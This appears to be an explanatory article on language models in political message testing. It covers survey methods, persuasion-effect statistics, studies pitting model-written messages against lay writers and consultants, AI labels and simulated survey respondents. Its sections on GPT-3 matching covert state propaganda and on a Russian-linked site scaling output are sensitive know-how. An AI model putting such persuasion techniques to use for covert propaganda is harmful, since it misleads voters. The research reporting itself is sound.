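# Language models as political message testers and persuasive drafters

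## How were political messages tested before language models, and what do the models add?

Message testing measures how a sample of people reacts to several possible messages before a campaign, party or advocacy group chooses one. American campaigns have done it for decades, with methods ranging from ten-person discussions to randomized experiments with thousands of participants. Since about 2023, researchers have also studied the use of language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of this work. A model can write the messages, simulate the people they would be tested on, or argue with voters directly. This section describes the older methods first because they measure different things, and a claim that a model is "good at persuasion" means little unless the reader knows which one was measured.

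### The older tools

In a focus group, a moderator leads eight or ten people in discussing a candidate, a slogan or a policy. Researchers learn which words people use and what they associate with a phrase, and they see reactions that no questionnaire records, such as an embarrassed silence. They can't reliably estimate what share of voters hold a view, because the group is too small, its members influence one another, and recruitment skews it. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, says in Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026) that focus groups have left out both the poor and the rich and included too many white, educated, middle-class people.

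The best-known phrase to come out of focus groups is probably "climate change". In 2002 the Republican strategist Frank Luntz sent his party's candidates a memo recommending it. His focus groups had found it less frightening than "global warming", and one participant said it sounded like a trip from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale (CNN, 2019). Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global warming" or "climate change"?*, later compared the two phrases in a survey of 2,267 people. Among Republicans, 44.0% said that "global warming" was real and 60.2% said that "climate change" was, while about 87% of Democrats said so with either phrase. Luntz's focus groups had shown which phrase was less frightening but not how the wording affected belief, so they gave him no sign that more of his own party's voters would accept the problem as real under the calmer name.

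Polls test wording by counting responses rather than by holding a conversation. In 2009, Luntz's firm asked people which two goals they most wanted a company to pursue, and The Word Doctors' *Language of a Clean Energy Economy* (2009) reports that 47% picked "greater energy efficiency" and 12% "becoming carbon neutral". The firm advised clients to drop the second phrase. The phrases describe different goals, so this is only partly a finding about wording. A cleaner example is that Americans support spending on "assistance to the poor" more than spending on "welfare". In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated that old experiment in three samples and found that "assistance to the poor" raised support by 16.5 to 20.2 points on a 100-point scale.

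In a dial test, each participant turns a knob up or down while watching a speech or an advertisement. Software averages the positions into a moving line that shows how the audience's reaction changes from second to second. This helps an editor cut a clip. But a participant may turn the dial up because they liked a joke, without changing their views on taxes.

The randomized survey experiment is the only one of these tools built to measure a change of opinion. Researchers randomly assign people to see one of several messages or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about smoking, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups' answers should come only from the messages or chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much the answers might differ by chance.

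### A case: from "rights" to "commitment"

The American campaign for same-sex marriage is an unusually well-documented case of choosing policy language by testing. Third Way, a centrist think tank in Washington, spent three years on polls, one-on-one interviews with psychologists and small group discussions, ending with a national poll of 1,000 likely voters in July 2011. *Commitment* (Erickson, 2011) reports the results. Asked why "couples like you" marry, 58% of respondents chose love and commitment and 22% chose rights and benefits. Asked the same about gay couples, 38% chose each answer. Most of those who answered "commitment" were comfortable with gay couples marrying, and most of those who answered "rights" were not. Advocates had talked about rights for years, but Erickson told them to talk about commitment instead, at least with undecided voters. Sixty-one percent of respondents found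 a message about commitment convincing, while 52% agreed that marriage was a basic human right that gay people should not be denied.

The campaign took the advice and ran advertisements known as "journey stories", which Hunter (2017) describes in *Varieties of Constitutional Experience*. In them, grandparents, clergy, Republicans and elderly veterans told how they had changed their minds. The lawyers then argued in court using the framing that had tested best with voters, and Hunter credits the whole strategy with preparing the way for the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

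The evidence for the switch was weaker than the percentages suggest. People who already like gay couples will tend to credit them with good motives, so comfort may produce the belief in "commitment" rather than result from it. The 61% and the 52% also come from two different questions. Erickson reports that 15% of the people at the midpoint of the comfort scale after hearing the opponents' attacks had moved to the supportive side by the end of the poll, but no comparison group heard something else, and people at a midpoint shift anyway. Better support comes from a 2011 University of Washington survey on a related subject, which Hunter recounts. Voters heard one of three prompts before a question about an anti-discrimination law. An appeal to equal rights failed to raise support for the law, and respondents who opposed legal recognition of same-sex couples were more hostile to the law after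 that appeal than after one that attacked "special rights".

### The persuasive effect, and why it is expensive to measure

The marriage poll did not measure the persuasive effect, which is the difference in average opinion between people who received a message and a control group that did not. If 52% of those who read a message support a policy, and 48% of the control group do, the effect is 4 percentage points. The 52% alone is not evidence of persuasion, since most of those people would have supported the policy without the message.

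Chance affects the measured difference between the groups. With 1,000 people in each group, as in the example, and opinion split nearly evenly, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error from drawing these people and not others) is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 2.2 points. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error, so the 4-point effect falls just short.

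Telling which of two messages works better is harder still, because both may work. To detect a difference *d* between them, a campaign needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*² people per message, where 1.96 is the usual threshold for ruling out luck and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference of one percentage point requires about 39,000 people per message, and halving the difference quadruples that number.

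| Difference to detect | People per message, opinion asked once | People per message, opinion asked before and after (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2,500 | 900 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 | 57,000 |

Asking people the same question before and after they see a message is the main way to reduce the number of respondents needed, as the right-hand column shows. People differ from one another far more than any message changes them, and a researcher who knows where each person started can subtract most of that variation. If *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second answers, the test needs only 1 − *r*² times as many respondents. Researchers long avoided asking twice because they feared that people would stick to their first answer to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without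 Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies and concluded that the fear was unfounded. They estimated that a test that needs 1,000 respondents when it asks once would need 200 to 600 when it asks twice.

Jordan and colleagues tested this again with 13,163 people and found the concern partly justified. Asking twice shrank the measured effects by about 20%. It also cut the standard error by a median of 49%, though by only 31% to 48% in the experiments that resemble a message test, where separate groups read different texts. On balance, the added precision outweighs the smaller effects. But a true difference of one point is then measured as 0.8, which raises the required sample from the 14,000 in the table to about 22,000.

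Campaigns seldom find differences of more than a point between messages. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed every experiment of this kind that the testing company Swayable ran on candidate advertisements in 2018 and 2020, a total of 146 experiments with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement moved vote choice, measured straight after viewing, by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. Individual advertisements typically differed from the average by about half its size, which in 2020 meant half a point or less. Tone, messenger, emotional appeal and the use of facts explained very little of the variation, and features associated with success in 2018 were not associated with it in 2020, so campaigns could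 not rely on general rules to pick the best advertisements.

Half a million respondents spread over that many videos leaves several hundred for each, far too few to show that one advertisement is half a point better than another. Testing can still help, because a campaign that picks the top scorer in a noisy test does better on average than one that picks without testing. In simulations based on the archive, the best share of a media budget to spend on experiments was above 10%. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* says that the company tested messages for the great majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

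Survey respondents have become harder to find. According to Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling*, 36% of the people the Pew Research Center telephoned in 1997 agreed to talk, compared with 6% in 2018. Surveys can also measure only opinions and intentions, while campaigns want votes. However, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which compared effects within 317 studies, found that messages' relative effectiveness was much the same whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The ranking of messages therefore tends to hold even where the size of their effects differs between measures.

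### What a language model is

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word is to come next in a text (strictly, each token, which may be a word or part of one). After "The committee voted to" it might give "approve" a high probability and "banana" almost none. The program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it has written a sentence or a whole speech. Developers train the model by running it on a very large amount of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions.

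A model at this stage mostly just continues text. If asked for a campaign leaflet, it may write another request, because many web pages list one request after another. Developers use post-training to make it answer requests instead. They typically start by training it on examples of good responses. Then they have it generate its own responses and adjust it towards those that score well on some measure of quality.

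People are too slow to grade millions of responses, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, whose only output is a score. In the common version, people choose the better of two responses to the same request, and the reward model learns to assign scores that predict their choices. If response A scores *a* and response B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%.

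Developers can use the finished reward model to train the language model, or they can leave the language model unchanged and use best-of-*k* selection, which means generating *k* drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. The score can predict how people would rate a text or, if the reward model is trained on data from persuasion experiments, how far the text will shift opinion. Both training and selection improve the drafts on whichever of these the score predicts.

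### Three jobs a model can take over

The first job for language models is drafting. A model can write a hundred versions of an appeal in minutes, while a consultant's team may write five in a day. But by the arithmetic above, testing each added message still takes more respondents, so campaigns run short of readers before they run short of drafts. A campaign that asked each respondent's opinion only once would need 3.9 million respondents to separate a hundred messages to within a point.

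The second use of language models is to stand in for the test audience. In the simplest version, as Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* explains, someone gives a chatbot a voter's demographic profile and asks it to answer as that voter would. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues discuss simulating whole focus groups this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. The saving is real only to the extent that simulated respondents react as real ones do.

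The third job is talking to the voter, for which the older tools offer no precedent. An advertisement shows everyone the same fixed message. A canvasser can answer objections, but only at one household at a time, while a language model can answer them in any number of conversations at once. Because the replies are not written in advance, a campaign cannot test them before sending them and can only test the system that will produce them. It can still measure persuasion as before, by comparing the opinions of people who had the conversation with those of a control group who talked about something else.

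### Persuasion, approval and acceptance

A message persuades people if it changes their opinion on the issue, which only a comparison with a control group can show. Approval is a favourable judgement of the text itself, which people give by calling it convincing, turning up a dial or choosing it over another. It is far cheaper to collect, and testers have often used it as a substitute for persuasion, but it is a poor one. Across 151 pairs of messages with both kinds of measurement, the message that people rated as more persuasive was actually more persuasive in 58% of cases, which is not significantly better than chance.

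This is surprising, because people who rate a message highly do tend to hold the opinion it argues for. An invented example shows how both can be true. Four people read message A, rate it 8, 7, 6 and 5 out of ten, and afterwards support the policy at 7, 6, 5 and 4. Four similar people read message B, rate it 7, 6, 5 and 4, and support the policy at 8, 7, 6 and 5. Across all eight people, higher ratings go with higher support (the correlation is 0.67). But A has the higher average rating, 6.5 to 5.5, while average support is higher for B by the same margin, so a campaign that chose by ratings would send out the less persuasive message.

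Acceptance is different again, because a person can let a proposal go ahead, by voting for it, signing it or not objecting, without changing their opinion or liking the text. Hunter writes that the journey stories were meant less to get people to endorse same-sex marriage than to persuade them that the time had come to allow it. In Erickson's poll, 32% said they would be glad if gay couples could marry, and another 23% said they would not like it but would find it acceptable. The second group made up two in five of the resulting 55% majority.

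## Are political messages written by models as persuasive as those written by people?

Models and people write roughly equally persuasive static messages, meaning fixed texts that people read once. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with people, with 17,422 participants in all, and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The significance of this result depends on who wrote the human messages, because matching a paid consultant is more impressive than matching a survey participant. Researchers have tested models against both.

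### Models against lay writers

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. The researchers filed their questions and analysis plans before collecting the data. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, both long obsolete.

In the first experiment, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of a smoking ban in public places. Fifty people from an online survey panel received the same instruction, with $100 promised to whoever wrote the most persuasive message. Another 300 people each read five of the model's messages and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade, and some participants were shown messages chosen this way. A control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. The second experiment repeated this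 design with GPT-3.5 and a ban on assault weapons. The third had no human writers and tested GPT-3.5 on a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration.

Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The table gives the persuasive effects in points on that scale.

| Policy | Participants | Model's message | Lay writer's message | Model's message, chosen by a person |
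|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 1,203 | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 2,016 | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Four other policies | 1,610 | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

All of these effects are distinguishable from zero, but the differences between the model and the lay writers are not. The two could still differ substantially in persuasiveness. Taking the lay writers' effect as given, the 95% confidence interval runs from half as persuasive to 1.6 times as persuasive for the model's smoking ban messages, and from a quarter to 1.3 times for its assault weapons ban messages. The model's messages were also nearly a fifth longer, which may have helped them.

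In the second experiment, 94.4% of those who read the model's messages thought a human had written them, as did 94.7% of those who read the human ones. On 100-point scales, readers still rated the model's messages as coming from someone better informed (by 3.6 points), more logical (3.5) and less angry (7.3), who told fewer vivid stories (9.4). The wording fits these impressions, since "I" and similar words made up 0.66% of the lay writers' text and 0.01% of the models'. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models persuaded through facts and calm reasoning, and people through originality and personal appeal. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign these impressions, so being persuaded may have led readers to think better of the author.

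The lay writers were a weak benchmark. They had no research or colleagues to draw on, and nobody tested their drafts before use. Matching them shows that a model could replace a volunteer who writes letters to the newspaper, but not that it could beat a message that a campaign had already tested. However, professional skill may add little to a single message, because the campaign advertisements in Hewitt and colleagues' archive differed little in their effects.

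More recent models do a little better than lay writers. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political issues. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a version based on the writer's rating, notes or paragraph. The writers could edit this version but left it unchanged 77% of the time. In June 2026, 7,996 other people read a selection of the paragraphs, and the AI-assisted ones shifted their opinions by 1.41 points more than the unaided ones.

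The writers in this study were explaining their views, with no prize for changing anyone's mind, so they were easier to outperform than Bai and colleagues' writers. The model's version was no more persuasive when it left readers with much the same impression of the writer, but it was 2.87 points more persuasive when it changed that impression most. Since the models changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph came across weakly, much of the gain probably comes from raising poor writers to a common standard. The models were current in mid-2025, so even this test is more than a year behind the systems in use at the end of 2026.

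### Models against professionals

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight consultants from American political consulting firms. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, arguing for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote messages of the same average length. In late 2023, 4,955 people, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, each read either three messages or none. GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for these positions and by 2.4 points when arguing against them.

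All eight consultants were Democrats, however, and GPT-4's advantage came almost entirely from right-wing arguments. It was 6.3 points ahead in arguing against vaccine mandates, 4.1 in arguing that elections are rigged and 3.4 in arguing for deportations. GPT-4 and the consultants did not differ significantly on the left-wing side of any issue. The consultants did not obviously skimp on their right-wing messages, which were as long as their left-wing ones, but people may argue badly for things they don't believe. It is fairer to say that GPT-4 tied with professionals who were arguing for their own side. Even then, the professionals were at a disadvantage, because they normally work in teams, sometimes for weeks, and may be more used to writing slogans or speeches than eight-sentence arguments.

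The experiment also tested partisan role-play, in which GPT-4 adopted the language and beliefs of a committed Democrat or Republican without naming the party. Earlier research had found that people are more open to arguments from those who resemble them. When the role matched the reader's party, messages arguing for a position did 1.2 points better than plain GPT-4's, and messages arguing against one did 1.3 points worse. Neither difference was significant. The impersonation was not very convincing, as readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. Open appeals to party loyalty, which the instructions ruled out, might have worked better.

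In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3 with professional state propagandists. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian. For each, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three new articles. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Agreement was 24.4% among people who had not read an article on the topic, 47.4% among those who had read an original article, and 43.5% among those who had read one of GPT-3's.

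The effects of about 20 points are much larger than the 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues measured, probably because few readers had ever thought about Saudi Arabia and the border wall, while most Americans already have a view on guns.

A little human help made GPT-3's articles about as persuasive as the propagandists'. Two of its 18 articles never made the intended point, and leaving them out raised agreement to 45.6%. Giving GPT-3 a cleaner statement of the point and better-written examples raised it to 46.4%. Neither figure differs significantly from the 47.4% for the originals. With the better instructions and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That last figure overstates what a real propagandist could achieve. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles using the same survey answers they then averaged, so some will have ranked first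 by luck, and a propagandist has to choose before seeing the results.

A model may be useful to a propagandist even if its messages are only as persuasive as those written by people, because it writes much faster. DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site posing as an American news outlet, copied other outlets' articles until September 2023 and then began rewriting them with GPT-3. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level and that, in a survey experiment, the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones.

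### Do larger models write more persuasive messages?

After GPT-3 nearly matched professional propagandists, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models would be much more persuasive. Their paper, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, compared 24 models. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers gave these the same brief post-training to isolate the effect of size. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading commercial models of the time. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, such as abolishing the electoral college, for a total of 720. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults read one message or none and then gave their opinion.

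A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural log of the parameter count, so doubling a model's size added about 0.9 points (1.26 × ln 2), whether from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion or from 35 billion to 70 billion. Since each doubling costs more than the last, the returns diminish quickly. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, which was probably at least dozens of times larger.

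*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the first posted version of these results, referred to an "imminent ceiling". But a logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so on this one every tenfold increase in model size would keep adding 2.9 points. The published version is more careful and bases its argument on two further findings.

A curve that flattens out fitted the data somewhat better than the logarithm. It implies that a model ten times larger than the assumed size of the biggest ones tested would gain less than one point, and a model a hundred times larger would gain 1.25 points. But these estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve. A power law fitted only moderately worse, and it implies that the gain could be as much as 5 points.

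The larger models' advantage seems to have come from reliably writing a coherent message on the assigned subject. The researchers gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the right side. Models that averaged 2 or less did not persuade at all, and persuasiveness climbed steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this task-completion score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Message length, reading level, and moral and emotional language did not predict it either. The two commercial models already had perfect scores. This analysis was exploratory, and the score may stand in for some other quality that improves along with it. But the result fits Goldstein and colleagues' experience with GPT-3, whose average was lowered by articles that missed the point.

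These results seem to reflect the limits of short messages more than the limits of what models can do. The study compared the models' messages with ten human-written ones that earlier research had found persuasive, and no model significantly beat them. Models and competent human writers probably performed similarly because both had only 200 words, read once, to persuade someone they knew nothing about. In conversations, newer models have moved opinions more than campaign videos did in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), and more than expert human persuaders did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages clearly beat a generic one.

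Increasing a model's size is also only one way to improve it. None of the open models was trained to persuade, and the commercial ones probably weren't either. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such training could raise the maximum persuasiveness.

Choosing among several drafts could make messages more persuasive even without better models, because the limit applies to the average draft. Messages on the same issue varied in their effect with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, beyond what chance differences among readers would produce. The best of three drafts should on average beat a random one by 0.85 standard deviations, or 2.9 points, as much as the logarithmic curve gives for a tenfold increase in model size. That is an upper estimate, since the spread includes rambling messages from very small models, and it assumes that someone can tell which draft is best. In Bai and colleagues'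 first two experiments, the drafts people chose from sets of five beat a random one by only 0.9 points, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The same variation is a reason to discount GPT-4's largest wins over the consultants. Each side had only three messages per position. If those varied as much as the 720 did, chance differences between the messages would typically produce a gap of 2.8 points between equally good writers on any one position (3.4 × √(2/3)).

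### Does it matter if readers know?

Readers have grown more suspicious without getting better at spotting AI text. About 5% of participants in Bai and colleagues' experiment suspected that a model had written what they read. A year later, in the experiment with the consultants, over 22% suspected this, but so did 25% of those who had read only human messages. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act therefore require labels on some AI-generated content, and some people hope labels will make readers more critical.

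Direct evidence indicates that labeling a message as AI-written changes its persuasiveness very little. In a 2024 experiment, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message on one of four low-profile policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). They randomly assigned participants to see a label naming the author as an expert AI model, a label naming the author as a human policy expert, or no label. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points after participants read the message, but there was no control group, so the message may not have caused all of the rise. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, and 0.1 points more than with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant.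 Older participants were an exception, responding less well to the AI label than to the human one. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 3 points but could have missed a smaller one.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample, 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses. Participants read an article about a universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. Half of them saw a note at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in learning about the policy, but it had no significant effect on their support for the policy.

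So a label can reduce approval of a text while leaving its persuasive effect intact. This may explain why earlier work made labels look more powerful. In an experiment that *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* recounts, people rated AI-written vaccination messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until they learned the sources, and then preferred the agency's. Those were ratings of messages. Not every result fits, however. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. In the opposite direction, Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to messages they disagreed with when they believed an AI had written them, according to Stanford Graduate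 School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*

Survey participants also have to read the message, whereas voters can throw it away. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research measures attitudes after this kind of forced exposure and ignores whether people consider AI outreach legitimate. An AI label at the top of a leaflet might lose a campaign readers or goodwill without making the argument less persuasive to those who read on.

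A label's content may matter more than its presence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested conversations, telling people that they were talking to an AI did not measurably change how far their opinions moved, but telling them that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive.

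## Can a model stand in for the people who answer a survey?

A language model that answers a survey question as thousands of described people can often come within several points of the public's average answer. It is much worse at reproducing how people differ from one another, and worst with the voters whose views are hardest to guess. Campaigns are still interested because real respondents are scarce and simulated ones are nearly free. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, and that Gallup has begun researching simulated respondents. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) paid between half a cent and one cent for each simulated person's answers to 27 questions.

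### How the method works

The researcher first builds personas that match the population. To do this, the researcher can copy the profiles of real survey respondents or sample from a table of how many people of each kind live in a place, such as white women in Ohio aged 30 to 44 with a degree.

The model then receives each persona as text, followed by the question. The researcher can read the model's next-word probabilities instead of having it choose an answer. Suppose a persona's text ends with "In 2016, I voted for" and the model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.30 and "Clinton" 0.20. The researcher ignores all other words and divides 0.30 by the combined 0.50, which gives this persona a 60% chance of having voted for Trump. If the developer does not reveal the probabilities, the researcher can have the model answer many times and count the answers.

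The last step is to average over the personas:

estimate = Σ *wᵢ* × *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the predicted probability for persona *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of the population it represents, so the weights sum to 1. If half the population resembles a persona with a probability of 0.9, 30% resembles one with 0.2 and 20% resembles one with 0.5, the estimate is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.10, or 61%.

The people whose internet writing supplies the model's training text are not a cross-section of voters. To address this, the researcher uses the model only to predict what each kind of person would say, then weights those predictions to match the mix of people in a census or a good survey. But weighting can't correct errors in the predictions themselves. If the model overstates support among pensioners by ten points, it will still do so when pensioners are given the right weight.

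### The founding result and its early critics

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, named the method silicon sampling and tried it with GPT-3. For each respondent in three waves of the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, they turned the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and interest in politics into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how that person had voted.

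| Election | Republican share of the two-party vote, real respondents | Republican share, GPT-3 | Cases where GPT-3 matched the real person's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

These figures started the field, but they are less impressive than they seem because the backstories included each person's party, and a strong Republican's vote is easy to guess. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in all three years. Among independents who leaned to neither party, it matched 59%, 62% and 53%, when random guessing would have matched about half.

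GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could have included the results of the first two elections but not the 2020 one. The 2020 estimate was also the least accurate of the three, off by 6 points on Trump's share and therefore by 12 on the gap between the candidates. But the model matched individual respondents most often that year, so a high rate of individual matches doesn't guarantee an accurate total.

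Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-3 list four words that each persona would use to describe Democrats or Republicans. They showed these lists and real people's lists to 2,873 judges, who thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The judges correctly guessed the writer's party for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's. Generating the lists cost $29. Argyle and colleagues recommended silicon samples mainly for trying out question wordings and hypotheses before paying for human subjects.

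In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) first tested models without giving them a persona. They put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models and compared the answer probabilities with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it. They measured how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other, so if the public said "a great deal", "a fair amount" counts as closer than "not at all". On most topics the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

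Models post-trained on human feedback were generally further from public opinion than those trained only to predict text, and their answers had shifted towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden. This matters for silicon sampling because Argyle and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 without such training, while nearly every model a campaign can now buy access to has had a great deal of it. Telling the models to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly, and Mormons, widowed people and those over 65 remained badly represented.

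Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, repeated the exercise with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They gave the model the profiles of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 and had it rate, 30 times per profile, how warmly that persona felt towards groups such as Muslims, Christians and the two parties, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's average ratings put the groups in nearly the same order as real people's did, and each was within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a lenient test because people's answers vary so much on this scale.

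The simulated answers were much worse at reproducing the relationships between people's characteristics and their answers. Bisbee and colleagues used regression to estimate how each characteristic, such as age or income, is related to warmth towards each group when the other characteristics are held constant. In 48% of cases the simulated estimate differed significantly from the human one, and in about a third of those it had the opposite sign. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, with errors of 10 to 20 points for some groups.

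The simulated answers also varied too little, which would mislead anyone planning a real survey. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting that hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. They got 129 using the human data and 16 using the simulated data. A campaign that sized its message tests this way would recruit far too few people and mistake noise for results.

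They also ran one simplified prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June answers were close to April's. Then OpenAI updated the model, and in July the differences between high and low scores were about a quarter smaller. On average, a score of 20 in April became 34 in July. A pollster who tracked opinion with this tool would have mistaken the effect of the update for a decline in political hostility among Americans.

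### What does 85% accuracy mean?

The most widely quoted figure in favour of simulated respondents comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the short persona with an interview. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their life and views, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the model's prompt and asked the model to answer as that person would. The 177 questions came from the General Social Survey, a standard academic survey of American attitudes.

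The simulations got 68.85% of people's survey answers right. When the participants took the same survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the reported result, that the simulations replicated people's answers "85% as accurately" as the people did themselves. The division is reasonable, since nobody should expect a model to predict a person's answers better than the person can repeat them, but a campaign that relies on such a simulation will still be wrong about nearly one answer in three.

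Simulations given only the person's age, gender, race and ideology scored 0.71 on the same ratio, which corresponds to about 58% of answers right. Those based on the two-hour interview got about 11 more answers right in every hundred. Random guessing would have got 27% right. Most of the simulations' accuracy came from four facts that any voter file or short questionnaire could supply, or from information about which answers are common.

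Park and colleagues also ran five social science experiments on the participants and their simulations. The same four experiments produced a significant effect in both groups, but in three of those four, the simulated effects were three to nine times too large in standard deviations. The simulations' shortage of variation probably explains some of this, because dividing by a standard deviation that is too small makes any effect look bigger.

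Interviews may make better simulations, but a campaign would still have to recruit a thousand voters for two-hour interviews before it could simulate them. It would save money only if it then questioned the simulations many times.

### The 2026 Senate races

All of these tests share a weakness. The results of elections and large surveys are widely available online, so a model may reproduce them from memory. A fair test needs an outcome that does not exist yet when the model answers.

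G. Elliott Morris, Benjamin Leff and Peter Enns ran such a test on 14 competitive US Senate races in November 2026 and reported it in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. For each state they drew 1,000 personas from a table with 21 million cells, adjusted to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party. They read each persona's vote probabilities from GPT-6, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, and froze the forecasts five weeks before election day. They then compared the forecasts with averages of real polls from the day of the freeze, checking both against the preliminary returns of November 5.

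| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin between the two parties (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

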